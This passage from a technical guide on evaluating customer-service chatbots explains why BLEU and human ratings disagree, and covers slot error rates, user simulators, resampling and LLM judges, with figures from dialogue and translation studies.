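| Chung and colleagues, MultiWOZ | 2 trained systems and InstructTODS | GALAXY, PPTOD, InstructTODS | InstructTODS ahead of both trained systems |
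| Ohashi and colleagues, Japanese | 2 trained and 2 general models | T5-large, T5-base, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | The same, by satisfaction |
| Ohashi and colleagues, English figures from earlier papers | 1 trained and 1 general model | T5-base, GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, T5-base, by satisfaction |

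## Why the rankings part and how to find the cause

BLEU and people can rank the same systems differently because of the references, the way BLEU weights words, the test conditions, what raters care about, or chance. Several of these can affect one comparison. You can look for the cause by keeping the systems' saved replies and the human ratings fixed, changing one part of the automatic scoring, and recomputing Spearman's rho. If the automatic ranking moves closer to the human one, the part you changed was at least part of the cause.

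### One reference for many good replies

A question about a late refund has dozens of acceptable answers, but the stored conversation contains only one. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that a system called MTTOD had an average BLEU of 19.47 on MultiWOZ, although 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. Its place in the ranking therefore depended mostly on the roughly one-third of its replies that happened to resemble the clerk's.

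Many near-zero BLEU scores are a hint, but short replies also produce them. A clearer sign is that human replies score below machine replies. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) tested this on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Crowd workers wrote four more replies for each of 6,740 points in 1,000 conversations. The table gives BLEU-2 on the 0 to 100 scale. Seq2Seq, HRED and CVAE are neural networks that generate their own replies.

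| | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|
| Program that picks a stored reply | 3.99 | 6.25 |
| Seq2Seq | 5.21 | 9.81 |
| HRED | 6.04 | 10.61 |
| CVAE | 6.56 | 10.33 |
| Human replies | 5.13 | 16.37 |

The human entry ranked fourth out of five when scored against one reference, and first by a wide margin when scored against several. That margin may be too large, because the same worker seems to have written the human entry and some of its references.

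Extra references also raised BLEU-4's correlation with ratings of single replies, from a rho of 0.03 to 0.22 on 500 replies. Agreement improved quickly up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. A rho of 0.22 is still weak, and everyday chat allows more varied replies than a refund enquiry does. Extra references seem to help more when replies are scored in larger groups. *deltaBLEU*, a variant of BLEU, uses extra references found elsewhere in the corpus. According to *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (2021), it reached a rho of 0.485 on groups of 100 replies, compared with 0.26 for BLEU with one reference, but stayed below 0.1 on single replies.

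A company can run this test on a few hundred randomly chosen customer messages. Three or four employees answer each message without seeing the stored reply. The company then scores every system twice, once against the stored reply alone and once against the stored and new replies together. Holding one employee's replies out of the references and scoring them as if they came from another system also helps.

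The new replies have to differ from the old ones, though. In machine translation, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) found that BLEU with several references agreed with human judgments no better than BLEU with one. They explain in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that professional translators share habits, so a second translation rewards much the same wording as the first. Employees who paste from the same template library would cause the same problem.

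### A wrong date costs one word

BLEU gives every n-gram the same weight, so reply A, with the wrong date, scored 81 while the correct reply B scored 18. Freitag and colleagues listed the 4-grams that accounted for most of one translation system's matches. The most frequent was the German for ", he said.", which matched 28 times. In a support chat, "is there anything else I can help you with" probably produces many matches in the same way.

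The remedy is to score the facts separately. For each reply, list the values it should contain, take the correct ones from the database, and count the errors:

slot error rate = (missing values + values that should not be there) / values required

The refund reply requires two values, the amount and the date. Reply A omits the correct date and gives a wrong one, which counts as two errors, so its slot error rate is 2/2, or 100 percent. Reply B's is 0. If slot error rate ranks the systems in the same order as the raters did, BLEU's equal weighting of words is a likely cause of the disagreement between BLEU and the raters.

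The fact scores may also show that the raters were wrong. This may have happened with InstructTODS, whose replies the raters preferred even though some of the facts in them were invented.

You can also measure how BLEU treats wrong values and rewording on your own data. To do this, you can make two copies of 200 reference replies, change a single value in each reply of the first copy, and have someone reword each reply in the second without changing its values. You then score both copies against the originals. The copy with wrong values will usually score higher, and the difference shows how far a system that gives correct replies can fall below one that gives wrong replies in BLEU.

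### Imitation of the company's style

Suppose a system adds "good news" before the employee's exact sentence, "your refund of 40 dollars will arrive by friday 9 may", and "anything else today" after it. The reply grows from 11 words to 16, and the four precisions become 11/16, 10/15, 9/14 and 8/13. BLEU falls from 100 to 65, below reply A's 81.

Language models often add this sort of padding. *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024) compared them in six languages with models trained on the same task-oriented conversations as the test. Depending on the language, the language models scored 22.6 to 34.5 on BLEU, and the best trained models scored 26.8 to 46.4. The paper attributes the difference to trained models learning the references' word choice, sentence length and syntax, while the language models were 24 to 73 percent more verbose. DSTC10's winner,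 which had the lowest BLEU-1 of the five best-rated teams, may have lost BLEU points in a similar way.

But style is rarely the only difference between systems. *SpokenWOZ* (2023), a collection of spoken task-oriented conversations, also attributes language models' low BLEU to style, but it found that their poor results came mainly from looking up places that did not meet the user's needs. BLEU alone therefore can't show whether a system scored low because it was chatty or because it was wrong.

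Freitag and colleagues had linguists reword the reference translations of an English–German test set. In a first trial the linguists changed the wording too little, so the researchers told them to paraphrase as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then used the new references to re-score three systems that people had already rated for quality. The first system was trained only on pairs of translated sentences. The second added a program that rewrites the output in more natural German. The third was also trained on extra pairs that a machine had made from ordinary German text (back-translation).

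| | Translated pairs only | With rewriting program | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0 to 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, reworded reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first with the original reference, but ranked all three in the human order with the reworded one. Gaps of 0.2 points are too small to prove much alone, but the seven systems that people rated best in the 2019 translation contest show the same effect. Their published BLEU scores have a rho of 0.31 with the human ratings when scored against the original reference, and 0.98 against the reworded one. Raters judged the reworded references slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3), so the references people rate highest aren't always the best for scoring.

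To test whether style explains a chatbot's low BLEU, you can have writers reword the references, keeping every fact but removing the house style. Or you can have one language model rewrite all the systems' replies in the same plain style, check that no value changed, and score them again. If a system climbs several places, its low BLEU was mostly due to style. It also helps to show raters the rewritten replies, because they may have been rewarding style too.

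### Wrong values behind placeholders

Delexicalised text has placeholders instead of real values, so "your refund of [amount] will arrive by [date]" is correct whatever the software later puts in the brackets. Nekvinda and Dušek, who re-scored 13 MultiWOZ systems, note that this keeps errors in venue names out of the evaluation. Delexicalised text also prevents people from trying the system in conversation. Nekvinda and Dušek had the source code of 12 systems, and only four included scripts for putting the real values back.

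The placeholders themselves can be wrong. In one of the examined styles, the sentence "Cafe jello gallery has a free entrance fee" is changed to start with [address]. A system trained on such text learns the mistake and gets a higher BLEU score for repeating it.

Delexicalisation is a likely cause when a system ranks high on delexicalised BLEU but raters, who read finished sentences, complain about names, amounts or times. An evaluator can find the source of the errors by filling the placeholders twice, first with values from the correct record and then with whatever the system's own API call returned. If the system looked up order 7713 instead of 7731, the first version gives the customer the right date and the second gives her the date for someone else's order. Slot errors in the first version come from the placeholders, and any additional errors in the second come from the lookup. Comparing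 BLEU scores for the two versions is less informative than counting slot errors, because a wrong date lowers BLEU only slightly.

### Errors that build up over a conversation

The usual BLEU test gives the system the employee's earlier replies at every turn instead of its own. If the system misunderstands the customer at the second turn, that mistake is gone from the conversation by the third, whereas a real customer would still have to deal with it.

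Small differences per turn can therefore become large ones over a whole conversation. Suppose one system handles 98 percent of turns correctly and another 95 percent. If errors are independent and any error ruins the conversation, the systems will complete about 82 and 60 percent of ten-turn conversations.

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, measured the effect on MultiWOZ. They assembled 16 complete systems from published components, such as modules for interpreting the customer's message, deciding what to do and wording the reply, and ran each system through 1,000 tasks with a user simulator. They measured success essentially by MultiWOZ's Success rate, with a limit of 20 turns.

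The table compares a component's BLEU score, measured reply by reply, with the success rate of a complete system built around it. BLEU scores can be compared only within a group.

| What varied | BLEU | Successful conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording only** | | |
| Picks a stored human sentence | 33.1 | 80.9 |
| SCLSTM, which writes its own sentence | 51.6 | 43.0 |
| **Decision and wording together** | | |
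| HDSA | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| MDRG | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| LaRL | 12.8 | 47.7 |
| **Whole system in one model** | | |
| DAMD | 16.6 | 48.5 |
| TSCP | 15.5 | 11.8 |

In the first two groups, the component with the highest BLEU did not produce the best system. SCLSTM beat the stored sentences by 18.5 BLEU points, but the system that used it completed about half as many conversations and took twice as many turns (13.4 against 6.8). Takanobu and colleagues suggest that a low slot error rate may matter more than a high BLEU. In the second group, the Success rate measured turn by turn ranked the systems in the same order as the complete conversations did (LaRL, HDSA, MDRG), but BLEU ranked them differently.

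Other component scores had the same weakness. Of four programs for tracking what the customer wants, COMER was the most accurate, getting 48.8 percent of turns completely right, and MDBT was the least accurate, at 15.6 percent. Yet the system built on COMER completed 17.3 percent of conversations, while the one built on MDBT completed 18.8 percent.

The build-up was visible in longer tasks. The system with SCLSTM succeeded on 62 percent of tasks that involved one subject, such as a restaurant, 14 percent of those with two, and 13 percent of those with three. The system with LaRL succeeded on 55 percent, 59 percent and none, respectively. Only the two systems that combined hand-written rules with stored sentences still completed most of the three-subject tasks.

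However, the simulator may have favoured stored sentences. Its language-understanding component was trained on MultiWOZ, so it probably interpreted human sentences from that collection more accurately than newly generated ones. People tested only five of the 16 systems, none of them with SCLSTM or HDSA, so the evidence for the reversals in the table comes only from simulated customers. In the human test, 100 crowd workers talked to each system and said whether it had completed the task. The best system in the simulation was also the best in the human test, but its success rate was 62 percent with people, compared with 80.9 percent in the simulation.

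Stored histories can also make a system look worse than it is. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a customer wants an Indian restaurant and the system asks which part of town she prefers. In the stored conversation the clerk had asked about price, so the customer replies, "Expensive would be great." The system did nothing wrong, but it now has to continue an incoherent conversation. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the stored customer with a simulator that responds to what the system said, MTTOD's success rate rose from 85.4 to 91.0 percent and that of UBAR, a rival, rose from 82.8 to 92.0, which put UBAR first. A one-point gap over 1,000 conversations is well within the noise, as they more or less concede, so the two systems are best regarded as tied.

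One way to check for this cause is to break the success rate down by the number of turns or requests. A system that does well on short contacts but much worse on long ones is accumulating errors. Another check is to run every system on the same tasks under two conditions, once with the employee's earlier replies and once with the system's own replies and a customer who responds to them. If the two conditions rank the systems differently, the second ranking is more reliable.

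### Outcome, effort and waiting time

A customer who waits four minutes, types her order number twice and then gets a perfect sentence may still rate the contact 2 out of 5. No single reply contains the wait or the repetition, so comparing replies can't detect them. PARADISE, a framework from 1997, instead estimates satisfaction from task success and the cost of the conversation. A simple version for a chatbot would be:

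satisfaction = a + b × (problem solved, 0 or 1) − c × (turns) − d × (seconds of waiting)

A regression on rated conversations estimates the four numbers. Adding a term for the system the customer used shows whether one system still gets better ratings after controlling for these factors.

Sorting the conversations by outcome often reveals the cause without a regression. Suppose customers give both systems an average rating of 4.5 when the problem was solved and 2.0 when it wasn't. If one system solves 80 percent of problems and the other 60 percent, their overall averages are 4.0 and 3.5. The half-point gap comes entirely from the difference in solved problems, so better wording would not close it.

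Turn counts can be misleading because a short conversation may be one the customer abandoned. In Takanobu and colleagues' human test, the system built on DAMD had the shortest conversations, at 16.3 turns, but succeeded only 23 percent of the time, while the winning system took 18.6 turns. Comparing turns only among successful conversations avoids this problem.

Researchers can easily isolate the effect of waiting time by giving all recruited users the same system, delaying its replies by ten seconds for a random half of them, and comparing the ratings. A slower model with better answers may get lower ratings than a faster one only because users wait longer.

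### Chance and outliers

Five systems can come in 120 different orders. Only one of these matches the human order exactly and only one reverses it exactly, so a rho of 1 or −1 turns up by chance in 2 cases out of 120, or 1.7 percent. A rho at least as extreme as 0.9 in either direction turns up in 10 cases out of 120, or 8.3 percent. Under the usual 5 percent threshold, therefore, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal counts as significant. (Someone who had decided beforehand to look only for positive agreement could accept 0.9, at 4.2 percent.)

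| Number of systems | Smallest rho that is significant at 5 percent, two-sided |
|---|---|
| 4 | none |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 |

A low rho among five systems doesn't prove disagreement either. If their ratings differ by a tenth of a point, another group of raters might have ordered them differently. You can check how stable the order is by resampling. Each of 1,000 samples contains as many conversations as you have, drawn at random with repeats allowed, and you recompute every system's BLEU and mean rating for each sample. If two systems swap places in 300 of the samples, their order isn't established, so there is no disagreement about them to explain.

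Outliers, meaning systems much better or worse than the rest, can produce a high correlation between BLEU and human ratings that disappears among systems of similar quality. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined this using data from the 2019 translation contest. For English to Kazakh, Pearson's correlation between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.85 across 11 systems but 0.58 without two outliers. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 on the top four, even though the two groups shared three systems. Outliers can also lower the correlation. For Gujarati to English, removing one outlier that BLEU had scored too high raised it from 0.83 to 0.97.

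Their method for finding outliers uses only the human ratings. They compute the median rating and each system's distance from it, then multiply the median of those distances by 1.483. A system is an outlier if its rating is more than 2.5 times this result away from the median rating.

The human test by Takanobu and colleagues is a good example. The five success rates were 62, 27, 23, 23 and 14 percent. The median is 23, and the distances from it are 39, 4, 0, 0 and 9, with a median of 4. The cut-off is therefore 2.5 × 1.483 × 4, or 14.8 points, and the system at 62 percent is an outlier. Across all five systems, Pearson's correlation between simulated and human success rates is 0.84. Without the winner it is −0.30. The simulator clearly identified the best system, but it was no help in ranking the other four. (Takanobu and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.72, but those are calculated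 separately for each system, so they don't show whether the ranking of systems agrees.)

### When BLEU is worth keeping

BLEU takes very little compute and always gives the same score for the same files. Nekvinda and Dušek call human judgement irreplaceable but still consider such scores very important for developing models, and Freitag and colleagues make the same point about translation.

The best argument for BLEU is that it agrees more with people when the systems are alike. Mathur and colleagues observe that BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings in the translation contest changed every year from 2006 to 2016. They suspect that the low values before 2012 came from rule-based systems, which were good but used unusual wording. Once most entries used neural networks, the correlation was generally high. Similarity between systems would also explain why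 BLEU agreed better with human ratings among models trained on the same dialogues than in comparisons with general language models.

BLEU is therefore most useful as an alarm for regressions, meaning changes that accidentally make a system worse, within one family of systems. This holds under these conditions:

- The versions share the same underlying model and training data, and the change was not supposed to affect tone or length.
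- The references, placeholders and scoring script stay the same.
- The test set has thousands of replies.
- A drop leads someone to read the replies, and never rejects a version by itself.

Running the unchanged system several times shows how much its score normally varies, which gives a sensible threshold. The previous version's replies can also serve as references. A low score then means the replies have changed, which is useful to know even if they have improved.

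BLEU can help detect damage that success rates do not reflect. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of MTTOD to maximise task success, and its success rate reached 97.1 percent. One of its replies began "Cote is cb21uf", a restaurant's name followed by its postcode. The bad wording did not lower the success rate because all the information was there, but it probably would have lowered BLEU.

Even within a family, small BLEU gains mean little. Mathur and colleagues compared every pair of systems in the translation contest. Among pairs where one system had a statistically significant BLEU lead of less than three points, people saw no real difference in more than half. With leads of three to five points, that was still true of about a quarter. Where the BLEU difference was not significant, people preferred one system in half of the pairs. The exact thresholds won't carry over to dialogue,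 where scores are lower and there is usually more variety. Mathur and colleagues would replace BLEU with newer scores such as chrF, which compares runs of characters and so gives partial credit for different forms of a word. They are probably right for translation. sacreBLEU also computes chrF, so a team can easily report both.

BLEU is a poor choice for comparing a trained model with a prompted one, for judging a new prompt that changes the tone, or for choosing between vendors. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) notes that many recent papers on personalised and open-ended dialogue still use BLEU and similar scores as their main measure. It also warns that LLM judges need checking against human judgement case by case, so a company that replaces BLEU with an LLM judge should run the same tests on the judge.

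### The order in which to run the tests

Tests that need only existing data come first, and those that require new writing or new conversations come last. If one of the systems is a language-model agent and the others are trained on your own conversations, you can go straight from step 4 to step 7, because even repaired references will be a poor measure of the agent's quality.

1. **Chance.** Resample the conversations, look for outliers and check rho against the table. If the order isn't stable, collect more ratings before doing anything else.
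2. **Placeholders.** Put the real values back and score the full text. This takes a script and an afternoon.
3. **Facts.** Count the slot errors against the database. A system that often gives wrong dates or amounts should be out of the running, whatever the raters thought of it.
4. **Outcome, effort and wait.** Sort the rated conversations by whether the problem was solved, then compare turns and waiting times. This works only if people rated whole conversations.
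5. **Style.** Compare the length of each system's replies with the references, then reword one set of references and score again. One reworded set is enough to start with.
6. **More references.** Pay for these only if rewording has not brought the two orders together, and ask for answers that differ in content as well as in wording.
7. **Whole conversations.** Let each system continue from its own replies, with test users or simulated customers. This is the most expensive test and the closest to what customers will experience, so run it on the finalists even if an earlier step seems to have explained the disagreement.

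## How to test whole conversations offline

A test in which each chatbot continues from its own replies usually has four steps. Someone writes scenarios, a user simulator plays the customer in each one, a script checks what the chatbot did to the company's records, possibly with a final-state check like τ-bench's, and an LLM judge or a person grades how the chatbot treated the customer. The simulator and the judge are usually language models, and a poor choice of either can change which chatbot looks best.

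### Writing the scenarios

A scenario should fix everything besides the chatbot that could make two runs differ. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, has 213 scenarios. Each includes a goal with limits, such as a flight before 10 p.m. below a certain fare, along with a persona, a database for the agent's tools, and the state in which the database should end. A decision tree tells the simulated customer what to choose when the goal allows more than one option. Without it, the customer might accept a later flight in one run and refuse it in another, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the agent.

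For the customer with the headphones, a scenario could look like this:

- **Goal:** find out when the $40 will arrive.
- **Known facts:** her name, her email address and order number 7731, which she gives only if asked.
- **Choices:** she refuses store credit, and if the chatbot tells her to wait, she asks for a date.
- **Persona:** she writes short messages and leaves after two replies that don't answer her.
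- **Correct result:** the refund record is unchanged, and a reply gives Friday's date.

The set also needs requests that the chatbot should refuse or pass on to someone else, because otherwise a chatbot that approves everything will score well. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 132 customer-service cases built from the written guidelines of an existing dataset, with the deciding facts and tool results added by hand. In 71 cases the agent must approve or refuse according to the rules, and in 34 it must pass the case to a manager. The rest include cases where the customer misremembers a fact or the agent must first check the customer's identity.

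Simulated customers can also be built from old conversations. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested an agent at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. They turned call transcripts and transaction records into about 3,000 simulated customers. This keeps the requests realistic, but a transcript contains only what the customer told one employee. If the agent asks something the employee didn't, the simulated customer has to say they don't know or make something up.

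### Prompting the simulated customer

Deng and colleagues publish the prompt for their simulator. They tell the model to react to what the assistant wrote instead of following a script, to keep the facts of the case unchanged, and to invent nothing. The model must also distinguish facts the customer hasn't mentioned yet from facts she doesn't know, and end the conversation where she would naturally stop.

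The simulator never receives the company's policy, the tool results or the correct outcome, because a simulated customer who knew the right answer could lead the chatbot to it. The chatbot never receives the customer's persona.

Simulators still break these rules, so their conversations need auditing. Deng and colleagues had a second model check every conversation for invented facts, leaked answers and behaviour that contradicted the persona. In the customer-service cases, it accepted 92.6 to 95.6 percent of conversations, depending on the chatbot. Conversations with a simulated customer who bundles several questions together failed the audit 14.4 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent for a neutral customer. Bogavelli and colleagues discarded and reran any conversation in which the simulator broke the rules, which was 12 percent of trials across four systems. If left in, that many faulty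 conversations would be enough to hide the difference between two good chatbots.

### Impatient and questioning customers

Deng and colleagues ran 20 language models through their customer-service cases with eight personas and a neutral customer. For each case, the persona conversations started from the same opening message and first reply, so any difference arose after that reply. A conversation counted as complete only if the agent made the right decision, looked up the required records first, carried out the decision and ended the case as the policy prescribes. The table gives averages over the 14 models that were tested with the same simulator and judge.

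| Simulated customer | Completed (%) | Change from neutral (points) | Failed only because of the ending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72.5 | | 1.3 |
| Wants the reason for the outcome | 65.1 | −7.5 | 9.0 |
| Gives up early | 65.3 | −7.2 | 7.7 |
| Worries about side effects | 68.8 | −3.8 | 5.9 |

The agents decided about as well as before. They made the wrong decision in 8.3 percent of conversations with the neutral customer and in 7.7 to 11.5 percent with the other customers.

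The customer who gives up early says "never mind" when the agent refuses. In some cases she leaves before the agent can take a callback number and notify a manager, as the policy requires. On the 34 cases that need a manager, completion fell from 71.6 to 47.7 percent. The customer who wants the reason, by contrast, keeps talking after the agent has granted her request. Most agents answer that they can't see the cause and offer a manager, although the policy says to close the case. In one example, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service and then transferred her unnecessarily.

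Completion rates fall much more for some models than for others. With the neutral customer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 92.7 percent of cases and Grok 4.6 completed 87.1 percent. With the customer who wants the reason, Grok led with 84.1 percent to Claude's 80.3 percent. Each model's change has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the change in ranking could be chance. But a company whose customers often ask "why?" would learn little from a test with one agreeable customer.

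Deng and colleagues also had a judge score whether the agent met the customer's expressed needs, such as an exact amount or an explanation. Across the 14 models, the Spearman correlation between completion and this needs score was only 0.54. The clearest gap came from a customer who doubts a fact she has given and wants the agent to check it. Agents completed 73.2 percent of her cases, slightly more than with the neutral customer, but met her needs only 37.1 percent of the time because they usually accepted the fact without checking it. Completion also includes steps that no customer would notice. Two-thirds of the procedural failures were look-ups that the agent skipped, most of which would not have changed the answer. No real customers rated these conversations, so the needs score is at best a stand-in for satisfaction.

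### Voice agents

In *EVA-Bench*, the simulated customer speaks, and the agent has to recognize the speech correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues judge each conversation separately on accuracy and experience. A conversation passes on accuracy if the database ends in the right state and the agent keeps to the facts and the policy and pronounces details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passes on experience if the agent makes steady progress, keeps its turns short, and neither interrupts nor leaves long silences.

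None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its conversations on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate system, which chained a speech recogniser, GPT-5.4 and a speech synthesiser, passed 50.4 percent on accuracy but 0.7 percent on experience, mainly because of its timing. Callers waited more than five seconds on average when it had to call a tool. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which takes in and produces speech directly, passed 47 percent on accuracy and 57 percent on experience. Experience scores depend on where Bogavelli and colleagues set the pass mark for timing, but a five-second silence on the phone would bother most callers.

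A French accent lowered the chained systems' task completion by an average of 10 points, and an accent combined with café noise lowered it by 19. The systems that work directly on speech changed by at most 5 points. Misheard codes and names probably explain much of this, since the chained systems that transcribed them best also completed the most tasks.

Each system attempted every scenario five times. For scores given by a judge, differences between attempts at the same scenario accounted for 40 to 80 percent of the variation, and inconsistent judging for 6 to 38 percent. A tester with money for more runs should therefore run new conversations before regrading old ones.

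### How closely simulators resemble people

Zhou and colleagues, whose 451 test users played the customers in τ-bench, also had 31 language models play the same customers. The models were wordier and more polite than people:

| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |

Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and seldom expressed anger. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed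 this to those models' poor grasp of the instructions.

Better prompting is not an easy fix. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it had with real people.

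The choice of simulator model also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. People then attempted 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty with simulated customers. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. Part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed is a selection effect, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five will often succeed on a later try even with the same simulator. The gap on the 60 percent tasks is harder to explain.

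The simulator's errors also varied by dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that relies on simulated customers could therefore miss a problem that affects only some of its real customers.

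The NatWest figures are consistent with simulated customers being easy to handle. With GPT-4.1, the agent sorted simulated customers' reports 27.7 percent more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0 percent. The comparison is rough because the experts tested over several rounds and may have used earlier versions.

Someone choosing between chatbots needs a correct ranking more than exact scores, but there is little evidence on whether simulators rank chatbots correctly. Zhou and colleagues and *Lost in Simulation* each had people talk to a single agent, so their results show that simulators misjudge how well an agent does, but not whether they rank several agents in the wrong order. In the older MultiWOZ test by Takanobu and colleagues, which covers only five systems, people and a simulator agreed on the best system but not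 on the other four. As a sensible compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend running every agent through all the simulated tasks, having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

### Testing the simulator with planted faults

A simulator can pass an audit because the audit is weak. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; not the team that recruited the 451 people) checked this by making ten faulty versions of a simulator, including one that approves broken work, one that stops too early and one that favours a particular agent. The team then tested these versions with four published methods for evaluating simulators.

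The best two methods detected six of the ten faults. The method adapted from the 451-person study detected none. All four methods missed the simulator that favoured one agent, although this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of measures that detects all ten faults, but they also chose the faults. Their tasks involved building things such as web apps and games, so the counts may differ for customer service.

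A team can easily use this method for a support chatbot. It can instruct one copy of its simulator to accept any refund date, another to leave after the first reply, and a third to be more lenient with chatbot A. If these copies pass the audit as often as the normal simulator, the normal simulator's pass means little.

### Building an LLM judge

Final-state checks can't show whether a chatbot was long-winded or asked for an address properly. Gupta and colleagues assessed such qualities in Nubank's card-delivery agent by building a separate LLM judge for each yes-or-no question. Three operations analysts labelled every conversation and gave their reasons, and the majority decided the label. The team used 70 percent of the labelled conversations to improve the judge's prompt and the other 30 percent to test it.

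An optimising program called GEPA improved the prompts. It ran a prompt on labelled cases, had GPT-5.1 criticise the mistakes using the analysts' reasons, and kept the rewrites that did best. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model. The table gives the percentage of held-out cases on which the judge matched the analysts.

| Question | Labelled cases | Always guessing the commoner answer | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
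|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent fail to handle a card reissue? | 888 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Did it collect the address properly? | 90 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Did it check the delivery data? | 816 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Was it concise? | 246 | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

On the address question, the hand-written prompt did worse than guessing. It was about 12 lines long and produced a fail for the agent even in chats that involved no new card, or where the customer had confirmed the address on file. The optimised prompt had about 80 lines. Its first questions were whether the customer needed a new card, whether a physical card would go out, and whether it would go to the known address, in that order. The question of whether the agent had requested every part of the new address came after these, with the parts listed.

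The improvement on that question was measured on only 27 conversations (30 percent of 90). The optimised judge got 24 right, and guessing would have got 21. The 95 percent interval for the judge's accuracy is about 71 to 98 percent, which includes the 78 percent expected from guessing. The judge that checked the delivery data had about 245 held-out cases and was clearly better than guessing, but it was wrong on about one conversation in four.

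A judge can also have high accuracy while overlooking many failures. If the failures were the smaller group, six of the 27 cases, three mistakes could mean that the judge missed half of them. It is safer to report both the share of good conversations that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it passes.

Labels need to be collected carefully. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 Airbnb support agents choose between two suggested replies during live cases. Reviewers then checked whether the labels were consistent with what the agents wrote to the customers. The agents' labels scored 0.832 for consistency, compared with 0.635 for labels that people had made offline from stored logs. The agents' knowledge of their cases, their better labelling tool, or both could explain the difference. In a separate test, the timing of the labelling, during the case or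 afterwards, made almost no difference to these preference labels, so a company can collect them afterwards without keeping customers waiting.

### Why agreement between judges isn't accuracy

Gupta and colleagues also measured how well judge models agreed with one another on the reissue question. With the hand-written prompt, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0.00, and with the optimised prompt it was 0.745. Two other models, GPT-5 and o3, reached 0.950. Accuracy on the same question rose much less, from 77.8 to 82.0 percent. (The starting points are hard to reconcile, since a judge that gives every conversation the same label, as GPT-4.1-mini did, should be right only about half the time on a nearly even set of cases.)

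Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they lack the same information. Suppose experts fail 30 of 100 refund chats because the chatbot gave a wrong date. Two judges read only the transcripts, which don't show the correct date, so they pass all 30. Both also fail the same five correct chats for a curt tone. Their kappa with each other is 1, but each grades only 65 chats correctly, fewer than the 70 that a judge would get right by passing every chat. Giving the judges the order record would help far more than adding a third judge.

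They can also share habits from training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper suggests reasons including shared training and overly literal reading, but its data can't show which ones apply.

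High agreement between judge models still shows that the instructions are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, and low agreement is a good reason to rewrite them. Checking whether the judges apply the right rule requires expert labels.

### Facts and feelings

At NatWest, Atreya and colleagues had experts talk to the triage agent and answer yes or no on ten qualities, then compared their answers with those of a GPT-4.1 judge. On objective qualities, such as rule-following and factual accuracy, the judge matched the experts 76 to 92 percent of the time (79 to 92 percent in the paper's results section). On empathy and frustration, it matched them only about 60 percent of the time.

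Sixty percent is poor for a yes-or-no question. Atreya and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed about empathy, so the low figure may be partly due to the question. They also report no kappa or guessing baseline, so the higher figures may be less impressive than they look.

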